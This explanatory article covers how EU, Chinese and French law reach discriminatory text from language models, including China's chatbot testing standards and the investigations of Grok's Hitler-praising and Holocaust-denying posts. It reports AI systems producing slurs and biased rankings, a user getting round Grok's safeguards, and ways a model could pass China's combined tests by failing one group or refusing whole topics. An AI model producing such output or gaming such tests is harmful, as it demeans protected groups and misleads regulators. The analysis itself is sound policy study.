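# Regulation of bias in AI-generated text: which jurisdictions have rules on discriminatory outputs and how far they reach

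## What counts as a discriminatory output, and four kinds of rule that reach it

Regulation of bias in AI-generated text consists of the laws, official guidance and contract terms that apply when a language model writes something that demeans a group of people, or that treats or describes people worse because of a trait such as race or sex. A language model is a program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet. Language models power chatbots like ChatGPT, and businesses and schools also use them to draft letters, summarise documents, sort job applications and mark essays. Prejudices in the writing a model learned from can reappear in any of these tasks.

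Legal writers call biased AI-generated text a discriminatory output. Protected characteristics are traits on which the law forbids unequal treatment, and they vary by country. The European Union's equality directives cover sex, age, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. They do not cover poverty, so they do not apply to text that demeans welfare recipients unless it also demeans, say, a particular ethnic group.

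### Insults, patterns and scores

*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a legal study centred on the EU, divides discriminatory outputs into two types. The first, demeaning and abusive content, can do harm in a single instance, as with a racial insult or a crude stereotype. In 2016 Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make discriminatory remarks in less than a day, and Microsoft withdrew it. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked Google's chatbot Bard to promote 100 false and harmful narratives, some racist, sexist or antisemitic, and Bard produced the text in 96 cases. Training against bias makes a large difference. In a UNESCO study of models from that period, Meta's Llama 2 completed the phrase "a gay person is" negatively 70% of the time, while ChatGPT, which had more of this training, gave positive or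 neutral answers in 80% of cases.

The other type is inadequate representation, where each output may be unobjectionable on its own and the bias appears only across many outputs. For example, a model's answers about well-paid work might mostly feature men, while its answers about badly paid work mostly feature women. Measuring this requires a standard of comparison, and Hacker and colleagues list several that conflict. A balanced set of answers might show equal numbers of each group, or it might match each group's share of the population, its share of the occupation, or some target that society has not yet reached.

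A model can also assess an individual, by giving a job applicant a score or a student a mark. This is closer to what equality law has always dealt with, because somebody gains or loses by it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six freely downloadable models in the role of recruiter, rating candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.82 points lower when the job advertisement used "agentic" words (ambition and competition) than when it used "communal" words (warmth and cooperation). For men the drop was 0.26 points and not statistically significant.

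### One model, four texts

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and is not built for any single decision, and sells access to it. The model then produces four texts:

- (a) In a chat, it insults an ethnic group.
- (b) Professors use it to write reference letters, and the letters for women come out weaker than the letters for equally good men.
- (c) An employer uses it to rank CVs, and applicants from an ethnic minority land lower than their qualifications warrant.
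- (d) A school uses it to mark essays, and an essay in a minority dialect gets a lower mark than the same argument in the standard language.

The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, is the company that builds and supplies the model. The employer and the school are deployers because they use the system on people. One company can be both, for example when a developer runs its own public chatbot.

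The developer shapes the model's behaviour, and the deployer decides what to do with the output. Under EU equality law, as Hacker and colleagues describe it, liability falls mainly on the deployer and does not depend on fault, so an employer cannot excuse itself by blaming the software. They argue that the developer should be jointly liable, since skewed training data or feedback often causes the discrimination, and that the victim should be free to sue either. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) reports that liability in the United States has also traditionally rested with deployers, as the decision-makers, though recent case law suggests that developers may be liable too.

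### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a company announces that it will not hire people of a certain ethnicity. US law calls this disparate treatment, and lawyers often take the ban on it to mean that an algorithm should not use race or sex as an input to a decision.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, is a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a German employer that demands flawless written German for a job that does not need it. The demand applies to everyone but excludes mostly people of foreign origin. A law firm could probably defend the same demand, because its lawyers must draft precise documents. In the EU, an employer must show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by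 proportionate means. In the US, an employer can justify the practice with a business objective, but must drop it if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that objective equally well.

The essay mark (d) fits the indirect form. Dialect is not on the EU list, but it often correlates with ethnicity. The school would have to show that command of the standard language is part of what the essay tests. The CV ranking (c) could take either form, depending on whether the model uses a name that signals ethnicity or a neutral feature that correlates with it. Neither form requires intent under EU law, so both can apply to text generated by a machine.

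### Four kinds of rule

Four kinds of rule bear on these texts, and each reaches a different part of the example.

| Kind of rule | (a) Insult in a chat | (b) Weaker letters for women | (c) CV ranking | (d) Essay mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on content | Yes, if severe enough | Rarely | No | No |
| Rules on uses | Usually not | Only if the rule lists this use | Yes, where hiring is listed | Yes, where education is listed |
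| General equality law | Possibly, as harassment | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, where it covers education |
| Procurement and consumer protection | If a contract term or sales claim covers it | Same | Same | Same |

Rules on content forbid certain text whatever its purpose. Hate speech law is the familiar example. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, religion or origin. An insult in a chat may fall short of incitement, and a private chat may not count as public. Milder material is mostly lawful. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the sentence "men are more boring than women" would normally not break EU equality rules either. The threshold for prohibiting text is higher still in the United States, where freedom of speech carries more weight. A broader ban on "discriminatory" text could in principle cover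 the reference letters, but an official would still need to identify an offending sentence, and the letters may not contain one.

Rules on uses impose duties tied to a task, such as hiring or marking, and typically apply before anyone has suffered harm. The deployer or developer may have to test the system, document it or keep a human in charge. These rules suit the CV ranking and the essay mark, but they reach the insult only if it occurs within a listed task. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey that classifies the rules differently, finds that the most common method of regulating AI bias is to require testing, auditing, reporting or adjustment based on a system's results.

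How much such a duty achieves depends on the test. Zollo and colleagues compared four chatbots for hostility to women, using provocative questions written by seven other models. Llama3-8B looked worst overall but best when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. A developer free to choose its own method could therefore report a good result for a bad model, even unintentionally.

General equality law applies to employers, schools and shops whether or not they use AI. It covers the CV ranking fairly easily, since a rejected applicant has lost something the law recognises. It is less clear whether it covers the insult. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company director had discriminated directly by publicly saying he would not recruit "immigrants", and a later case applied the same reasoning to remarks made on the radio about gay people. Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions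 from these judgments: the statement must relate to an employer's actual recruitment policy, have a decisive influence on hiring (at least in the eyes of the group concerned), and be public. A chatbot's remark that some group should not be hired will usually fail the first two.

Hacker and colleagues find a better fit in harassment, which EU law treats as a form of discrimination. The law defines it as unwanted conduct, related to a protected characteristic, that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. One remark is usually not enough to create such an environment. In 2009, Germany's federal labour court declined to find harassment in xenophobic graffiti that an employer had left on a workplace toilet wall, because it affected only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues reply that conversation is the core of what a chatbot offers, and that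 a model which insults one user will probably insult others, so courts should presume repetition unless the company disproves it. Their argument is plausible, but there was hardly any case law on AI discrimination when they made it. The EU's newer AI legislation did not settle the question. De Caria (2025), in *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU*, concludes that discriminatory content outside the existing equality rules remains lawful.

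Procurement rules and consumer protection law apply to how a model is sold. A government that buys AI can write conditions about bias into the contract. These conditions can cover any text, including the reference letters, but they bind only suppliers that want the contract. Zollo and colleagues cite a 2024 memo in which the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test AI under conditions close to real use. An agency can require the same of its suppliers. Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead customers or treat them unfairly. If a developer advertises its model as free of bias and the letters show otherwise, the false claim may be unlawful even if the letters are not.

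### Why the reference letters are the hard case

The weaker letters for women (b) come from a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the study's finding that models writing reference letters described women as "warm" or "supportive" and men as "leaders" or "innovators". Every one of those letters could be favourable. A woman may never see hers, and nobody sees the letter the model would have written had she been a man. If she gets the post, she has no loss that a court can measure, and if she does not, the cause may be something other than the letter. Equality law generally requires a disadvantage tied to a decision, and a reference letter is not itself the decision.

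AI-generated text may influence a decision even when it does not make one. Zollo and colleagues created 250 CVs for a social work job and made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address suggesting a White, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small models summarised the CVs, and another model acted as the hiring manager. Each model's summaries scored almost the same for all four groups on a standard measure of quality, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Yet when the hiring model was given summaries by Llama-2-7B, it selected White candidates for interview at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic ones. The gap shrank markedly when Llama-2-7B summarised the CVs without names and the hiring model was given the names only afterwards, which suggests that most of the bias came from the summaries. The experiment shows that the wording of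 a summary can carry bias into a decision, but because the manager was simulated, it does not show how often this happens in real hiring.

Discrimination is also hard to prove. Most models have a random element and rarely give the same answer twice, so two letters may differ by chance. An investigator has to know how much the text varies when nothing about the person changes. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), on feedback to students, measured this by submitting the same 300 essays again with no change of gender. A regulator or a large deployer could do the same for reference letters, but an applicant with only one letter could not.

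It is also unclear whether current models still show the 2023 pattern. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, gave ChatGPT-5.0 thirty pairs of prompts for letters to surgical training programmes, changing only the applicant's name and pronouns. The letters for "Hannah" and "Eric" did not differ significantly in length or in their share of agentic or communal words, but Hannah's contained slightly more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication. When both applicants were called "Alex" and only the pronouns varied, those differences disappeared, but the women's letters contained more "prosocial" words. These results seem too weak to support Mao and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is subtle but systematic. They made about thirty comparisons in each round at the 5% significance level, where chance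 alone would produce one or two positive results, and the differences in one round did not appear in the other. The sample was also too small to detect slight effects. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) likewise found no broad difference between men and women in the agentic or communal words used in CVs that models wrote in German.

Regulators have no obvious short cut for checking whether a model produces discriminatory text. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models a standard questionnaire on sexist attitudes and then had them write reference letters. The questionnaire scores did not predict which models wrote sexist letters, and in some of the correlations, higher sexism scores went with less sexist letters.

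The user's prompt also affects how biased the output is. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays based on biographies of men and women. Under a neutral prompt, 61% of sentences about men and 59% of those about women used agentic language. Under a biased prompt, the figures were 63% for men and 29% for women. A developer who tested that model with neutral prompts could find almost no gender gap, and a prejudiced referee could still use it to write a weaker letter for a woman.

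## China's rules on discriminatory content in public chatbots

In August 2023, China became the first country with a binding regulation written specifically for generative AI, according to *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) with six other government bodies. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including foreign services that people there can use.

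The Measures place most duties on the "provider", a term they define differently from EU law. It covers any organisation or person that offers a generative AI service, including through an API, which lets other software call the model. A company that runs a public chatbot on a model it trained is a provider, and so is a company that builds a public app on someone else's model.

### A ban on content and a duty to prevent discrimination

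Article 4 deals with discrimination in two places. Its first paragraph forbids content that promotes ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination. The same sentence forbids inciting subversion of state power, damaging the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, violence or obscenity. The ban covers chatbot users as well as the companies that provide chatbots, although Zou and Zhang point out that Article 4 imposes no direct legal liability on users.

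The second paragraph requires companies to take "effective measures" against discrimination when they design the algorithm, select training data, generate and optimise the model, and provide the service. It names age, gender, health, occupation, belief, ethnicity, nationality and regional origin as grounds, but the list is not exhaustive.

The ban names only ethnicity, so it covers sexist text only if another law prohibits that text. The duty to take precautions also covers gender, but a provider with good precautions has arguably complied even if its chatbot occasionally produces sexist insults. The duty can also apply to problems that no ban on content would cover, such as skewed training data or a service that gives one group worse answers. In principle, it could even cover reference letters that are consistently weaker for women.

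The Chinese list of characteristics includes regional origin and occupation, which the EU's equality directives leave out. Unlike the directives, it does not name sexual orientation, and it covers disability only to the extent that "health" includes it.

### How technical standards turn the duty into tests

The phrase "effective measures" is vague, and technical standards define most of what it requires. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024 to support the Interim Measures. A national standard based on it, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. SAMR, the State Administration for Market Regulation, issues national standards together with China's standardisation agency.

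Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, seven concern other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The nine discrimination categories are the eight characteristics in Article 4 plus "other types of discriminatory content". The standard does not define discrimination, and the provider has to write its own procedures and criteria for recognising each risk.

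Testing begins with the training data. A provider must sample each source before collecting from it and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that mainly covers the first 29 risks, including discrimination. It must then filter all the collected data. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be clean, and software scans at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

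The provider also compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 100 for each discrimination category, and updates it weekly. Keywords help it to filter training data, check answers and detect what users type. For the model itself it needs three banks of questions, which it updates at least monthly. The current standard describes the tests as follows:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Discrimination questions | Sample | Pass mark |
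|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | At least 50 per category | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% clean in each check |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | At least 20 per category | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer what it should answer? | 500 | At least 20 each on topics such as gender, age and ethnicity | 300 | At most 5% refused |

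The last test makes it harder for a chatbot to pass the other two by refusing to answer. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning women or minorities would not insult them, but it also could not help someone asking about maternity rights or the history of an ethnic group. The bank of questions that a model should answer therefore has to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, customs and history, along with ethnicity, gender, age, occupation and health.

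The 2025 standard is stricter than the 2024 document in some respects and looser in others. Its question banks must cover every language the service supports, and images, audio and video if the service generates them. However, the 2024 document required three separate samples of 1,000 answers, checked by people, by keywords and by a classification model (software that sorts text into categories), while the new standard combines the two software checks. The 2024 document also made the list of risks a formal part of its requirements. The new standard puts the list in an appendix "for reference", along with the test methods, including the sizes of the question banks and the refusal limits. The 90% pass mark remains a requirement in the main text.

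*TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, classes the whole standard as recommended, unlike the mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content. But SAMR states that the recommended standard supports the filing and evaluation of services, so a company that wants regulators to accept its chatbot has good reason to follow it.

### Gender discrimination from question bank to result

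For example, a provider that builds the smallest question banks the standard allows would write 50 questions likely to draw out sexist answers, such as a request to explain why women should not lead companies, and add them to 1,950 questions on other risks. It would also define what counts as a sexist answer. If it then drew 1,000 questions at random, an average of 25 would be about gender.

The model answers all 1,000 questions, and staff mark an answer as clean if it contains none of the 31 risks. The model passes if at least 900 answers are clean. The provider then repeats the test using software to mark the answers.

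Because the pass mark applies to all the risks together, a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. If it gave sexist answers to all 25 gender questions and acceptable answers to the other 975, it would score 97.5%. Even if the sample happened to include all 50 gender questions, a model that failed only those would score 95%. The nine discrimination categories together would supply about 225 of the 1,000 questions, and a model could give discriminatory answers to 100 of them, or 44%, and still pass if it made no mistakes elsewhere.

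The refusal tests do little to correct this. With the smallest question banks, about 12 of the 300 questions that the model should refuse will concern gender discrimination. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would still pass, with a refusal rate of 96% against the required 95%. Likewise, about 12 of the 300 questions that the model should answer will concern gender, and a model that refused only those would have a refusal rate of 4%, under the 5% limit. A separate pass mark for each category would solve the problem, but the standard has none. Providers can write more questions and set themselves higher targets.

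A second weakness is that the provider can write both the questions and the marking criteria. Zollo and colleagues' comparison of chatbots showed that the result can depend on where the questions come from. SAMR also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then testing it again, but the standard does not require the final test to use questions that were not used in training.

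The standard's tests assess answers one at a time, so they miss bias that shows only across many answers. No test requires the provider to change a name from male to female and compare the answers. If a chatbot wrote lukewarm recommendation letters for women and glowing ones for men, every letter could pass. Article 4's duty is broad enough to cover this bias, but a provider could pass every test without discovering it.

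### Discrimination and political content in the same test

Despite these gaps, the Chinese rules are unusually concrete. Under most discrimination laws, a court decides afterwards whether somebody did enough. A Chinese provider knows before launch how many questions to ask, how many answers to check and what score it needs, and an inspector can ask for the records. These requirements also set a minimum level of effort, since a company that has never asked its chatbot about age or disability cannot claim to have followed the method. The standard also sensibly limits refusals, which a simple ban would not do. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, which makes the tests more likely to be workable and perhaps less likely to be demanding.

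The main criticism of these rules is that they also enforce political censorship. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standards into English, noted that some risks in TC260's 2024 document, such as algorithmic bias, are recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet. In its note on the 2024 draft of SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET described the main aim as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and listed hate speech alongside criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that a related draft on training data includes removing material that shows China in an unflattering light in its idea of safety.

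The aim of controlling political content can interfere with the aim of preventing discrimination. The political risks include content that harms the national image or undermines national unity. If a chatbot criticizes how the authorities treat an ethnic minority, a reviewer could mark the answer as a political failure even though its subject is discrimination. A cautious provider would train the model to avoid such answers, producing a chatbot that does not insult minorities but also cannot discuss their complaints. The bank of questions that the model should answer includes ethnicity, which offers some protection, but a bland or official reply is enough.

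The combined pass mark also lets a provider choose where to put its effort. The standard sets a minimum of 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each discrimination category. If a provider expects more trouble from a remark about the Party than from a remark about women, it can use up its permitted 10% of bad answers on remarks about women. A reasonable defence of the combined test is that providers have to test for discrimination alongside subjects the state cares about intensely, whereas they might not test for it under a separate law that nobody enforced. The published enforcement results give little help in judging how well they test for it.

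### Assessment, filing, complaints and penalties

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only from public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could influence what the public thinks or does. In the filing, as Zou and Zhang describe it, the company gives the CAC information about the service, its fields of use, the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of it. The company must update the filing within ten days of any change to this information. The 2024 TC260 requirements add that the assessment report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legality.

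Filing works more like a licence than a formality. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to open their services to the public less than a month after the Measures took effect. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed a national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 apps or functions, which call a model already on file, had completed a simpler local registration. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counted 48 more filings in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reported another 72 in the CAC's next two-month notice, bringing total filings to 868. The seven services that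 the CAC announced in July 2026 included phone AI services from two foreign brands, Apple and Samsung.

A provider that discovers illegal content after launch must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the matter to the authorities. The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to stop the model from producing the same content again, but the final text sets no deadline. Providers must also run a complaints channel with published procedures and response times, and users can complain directly to the authorities. Officials may inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

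Officials first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty for a breach, officials can issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. They can suspend the service in serious cases or if the provider refuses to comply. The draft also included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final Measures dropped them, as Sun and Zeng note. The CAC can ask other agencies to block access to a foreign service that breaks the rules.

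Zou and Zhang criticise the Measures for setting out administrative duties, which companies owe to the state, while neglecting civil ones. Someone demeaned by a chatbot can report it, but the Measures give them no claim to compensation. The Measures also provide no appeal for users when a provider restricts their accounts over supposedly illegal content.

### Enforcement so far

Chinese regulators publish large enforcement totals for their AI campaigns, but most of the problems they name do not involve discrimination. In 2025 the CAC dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products in about two months and announced that it would target AI-generated rumours and vulgar content next (The Star, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025).

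A larger campaign began on 30 April 2026. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), its targets included disinformation, violations of children's rights, distorted versions of classic literature and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content. The CAC also set out to check whether companies had registered their models, reviewed content properly and used safe training data. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase led to action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, and the removal of over 6 million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported 5.61 million removals and action against 49,000 accounts, apparently in the second phase, which concentrated on false information, violent or vulgar content,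 impersonation and harm to children.

None of these announcements mentions a penalty for discriminatory text, and no such penalty against a chatbot provider appears to be publicly known. The cases with published details concern other rules. The three platforms in Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) were punished for failing to label AI-generated content, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) likewise links the year's tougher enforcement to labelling and to new sector-specific rules. When the CAC opened a special complaints channel for AI in June 2026, it listed 14 types of problem. The list in GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* does not name discrimination, though a complainant could try reporting it as "insufficient" filtering or unsafe training data.

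Regulators may be acting on discriminatory content even though no case is known. Some of the millions of deleted items may have been racist or sexist, and officials may raise bias with a company privately before they accept its filing. But outsiders cannot tell whether the duty to prevent discrimination has ever changed what a chatbot writes. In its note on the final SAMR standard, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

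### An employer's CV screener and a public tutoring app

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, schools, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An employer that uses a model to rank CVs for its own vacancies is therefore exempt. The draft measures had no such exemption, and Sun and Zeng think comments from industry and legal experts led to several of the changes. They also mention an expert opinion, published on the CAC's WeChat account, that supports the supply of AI from one such body to another. On that view, a firm that sells screening software only to employers would also be exempt.

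An employer that ranks job applicants may well use a model from a public chatbot that has completed its filing, but the filing does little to help a rejected applicant. The tests required for filing check for discriminatory statements, and a ranking contains none because it is just a list of names. Nobody has to check whether equally qualified applicants from two ethnic groups get the same rank.

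Two older Chinese regulations might fill part of the gap. The rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content (2023), are not limited to services for the public, and Sun and Zeng read them as applying to any service that uses generative AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes both as rules for internet information services, which probably do not include an internal tool for screening job applicants. The algorithm rules forbid unreasonable differences in prices and other terms of trade based on a consumer's preferences or habits, but a job applicant is not a consumer. The applicant would have to rely on general law, such as the Employment Promotion Law, which prohibits discrimination in hiring on grounds including ethnicity and sex.

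Article 4 applies in full to a tutoring app that anyone can download, and the company behind the app counts as a provider even if another company built the model. The app needs a filing only if officials think it can influence public opinion, which is doubtful for an app that only corrects homework. If the app is suitable for children, the SAMR standard adds duties such as letting parents limit their children's time on it. CSAC's industry guidelines on services for children, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), refer providers to the same standard.

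If the app gives lower marks to essays with regional turns of phrase, Article 4 may fit better than EU law because it lists region as a ground of discrimination. The student would not need to show that the dialect stands in for ethnicity. But testing under the standard would probably not reveal the problem, as with the CVs, because a reviewer would find nothing to flag in a low mark with polite comments. The provider of a specialised app can also narrow the test by dropping subjects outside the app's field, such as ethnicity or gender, from the questions it should answer. The provider must then add those subjects to the questions the app should refuse, so a mathematics tutoring app could comply by refusing to discuss either.

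China may eventually replace this division between public and internal services. According to Sun and Zeng, a model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, an influential state think tank, did not appear to cover only services for the public. At the end of July 2026, the country's main planning agency announced that it would speed up work on a national AI law, Merits & Tree reported.

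## Grok's antisemitic and Holocaust-denying posts under French and EU law

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that runs inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. When users address Grok in a post, it replies publicly. In 2025 it praised Hitler in some of these replies, and in another it denied that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were built for mass murder. Paris prosecutors and the European Commission, the EU's executive, are investigating X over Grok, but by early December 2026 no court or regulator was known to have ruled on these posts.

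### The posts and the investigations

The French case began in January 2025, when a member of parliament and a senior official reported suspicions that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. In July the Paris public prosecutor's office handed the investigation to the gendarmerie (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The two offences the office named at that point concerned tampering with a data system and extracting data from it.

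That same month Musk announced an update to Grok and promised better answers. Shortly afterwards the chatbot spread antisemitic content, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to heise online's *Holocaust denial by Grok*. Poland's government urged the Commission to check whether the posts breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. On 19 September the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts. Such a request does not accuse a company of a breach.

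In November Grok wrote in French that the Auschwitz gas chambers were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and had ventilation suited to that purpose rather than to mass executions (European Jewish Congress, *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*). The Auschwitz museum publicised the post and argued with the chatbot about it. Grok later replied that the post was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that the gas chambers killed more than a million people (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*). Three French ministers complained to prosecutors, and two campaign groups, the Human Rights League and SOS Racisme, said they would do the same. The prosecutors added the post to their investigation of X and said they would examine how Grok works.

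Around the new year, Grok's images drew far more attention than its text. Users asked it to undress people in photographs, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show minors. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. On 3 February French investigators searched X's Paris offices, and the Parquet de Paris (2026) summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but Musk did not attend.

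On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings) under formal investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026). This status requires serious or consistent evidence against a suspect and comes before any decision to hold a trial. If the suspects fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

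X "categorically denies any wrongdoing". *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the company called the February search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", while Musk called the search a "political attack". In July 2025, X had accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. US justice officials have reportedly refused to help the French investigators, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory.

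Politicians helped start the case. The member of parliament who reported X belongs to President Macron's party, and three ministers were among those who reported the Auschwitz post. Their involvement has little bearing on whether the post broke the law, because France made Holocaust denial a crime decades before Grok existed and the text of the post is public.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for a deceptive system of blue checkmarks, an inadequate register of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, as PPC Land reports. The fine did not concern Grok's output. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for correcting DSA violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the Grok investigation continued.

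### Who commits the offence when a model writes the post?

French criminal law can apply to a single post. The ministers thought Grok's text might amount to two offences: denial of crimes against humanity, and racist defamation, which means publicly damaging the reputation of a group defined by its origin or religion. The prosecutors have kept only the denial offence. Their lists of offences from February and May include neither racist defamation nor any offence that clearly fits Grok's praise of Hitler the previous summer.

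The offence of denial covers only false claims about particular historical crimes, so it would not apply to a crude stereotype about Jews or an insult aimed at another ethnic group. It fits the Auschwitz post well because the sentence about typhus is a familiar argument of Holocaust deniers. The difficulty is identifying a person or company that committed the offence, since a language model cannot be prosecuted.

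One option is to hold the user responsible. Someone who pushes a chatbot into denying the Holocaust and then shares the result has arguably made the statement their own. xAI seems to favour this approach for images. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a user whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal pictures. But a user who asks an ordinary question about Auschwitz has not denied the Holocaust, even if the chatbot replies with a denial.

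X could also be liable, as the company that published the post. Social networks usually argue that they only store what users write, and EU law protects them from liability for illegal posts they do not know about. That protection covers information supplied by users, so it fits poorly with Grok's replies, which come from software that X itself put on the platform. Under French press law, the person who directs a publication is traditionally the first to be held liable, on the assumption that this person could have checked the text before it appeared. That assumption is hard to apply to Grok, because nobody at X reads its replies in advance.

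The prosecutors have also named xAI, which built the model, along with Musk and Yaccarino. They summoned Musk as the person who ran X in practice and Yaccarino as its official manager. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz post, so she probably could not be held responsible for it, though other parts of the case concern her time in charge.

Davies (2026), in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, describes the allegation as complicity in Holocaust denial by Grok. The prosecutors use "complicity" for the child abuse images, but for the Holocaust post they refer to denial "facilitated" by Grok, which leaves open who did the denying. Complicity would also raise a problem, because it normally requires someone else to have committed the main offence.

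Intent may be the hardest thing to prove. French criminal law, unlike EU equality law, generally requires it for an offence like this one. Prosecutors could argue that X and xAI knew from July 2025 that Grok might write antisemitic text and kept it running anyway. The defence could reply that knowing a model makes mistakes is different from wanting it to deny the Holocaust, and could point to the deletion and the correction. The case may therefore depend largely on what investigators learn about how xAI trained and instructed the model. For example, an instruction to question accepted history would be much stronger evidence of intent than a random error.

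### What the Digital Services Act requires of X

The DSA gives extra duties to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and these duties do not depend on who wrote the content. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as redesigning a feature, testing an algorithm or removing content faster.

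Article 34 covers the spread of illegal content, which means anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so Holocaust denial qualifies. It also covers harm to fundamental rights, including human dignity and non-discrimination, so a company may have to consider discriminatory text that is lawful but demeaning. In principle, this could include reference letters that are weaker for women than for men, if enough people used Grok on X to write them.

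A proper assessment of Grok would have started before X let it post publicly. X would have had to estimate how likely Grok was to write antisemitic text, in which languages, and how widely X's recommendation system would spread it. X might then have tested Grok with questions in French about the Holocaust, or held back its replies on the subject until they were reliable. Unlike China's standard, the DSA leaves such choices to the company, and the Commission decides afterwards whether they were good enough.

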